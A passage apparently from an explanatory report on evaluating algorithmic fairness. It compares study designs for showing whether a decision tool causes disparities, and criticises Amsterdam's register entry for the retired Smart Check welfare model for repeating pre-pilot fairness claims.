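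| Pilot without a comparison group | What happened, but not whether the model caused it | "During the pilot, the model wrongly flagged more women than men" |
| Audit of operating records | Where in the process a gap appears, if someone recorded each step | "Women were less likely to reach the shortlist for mid-salary jobs" |
| Comparison before and after a tool's introduction | The tool's effect, if nothing else changed at the same time | "After judges received the scores, the gap in releases grew" |
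| Random assignment of cases to staff with or without the tool | The tool's effect on decisions, as those staff use it | "Giving caseworkers the score reduced needless investigations in both groups" |

Only the last design directly tests causation, and an organisation would have to agree to it. Kentucky's reform allowed a before-and-after comparison, but the same law changed other parts of criminal justice, so researchers had to separate the effects. A benchmark experiment is still the easiest way to learn whether a new method works at all. Researchers who report one can fairly claim that the method reduced a gap on a named dataset, but they need other evidence to claim that it makes lending or hiring fairer.

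Amsterdam last edited its Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, and the entry correctly lists the model as out of use. But it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics", and that it can judge which applications need investigation better than staff can. Both claims come from tests before the pilot, and the model did not repeat those results on live applications. An accurate entry would include this and give the date and data of the tests.
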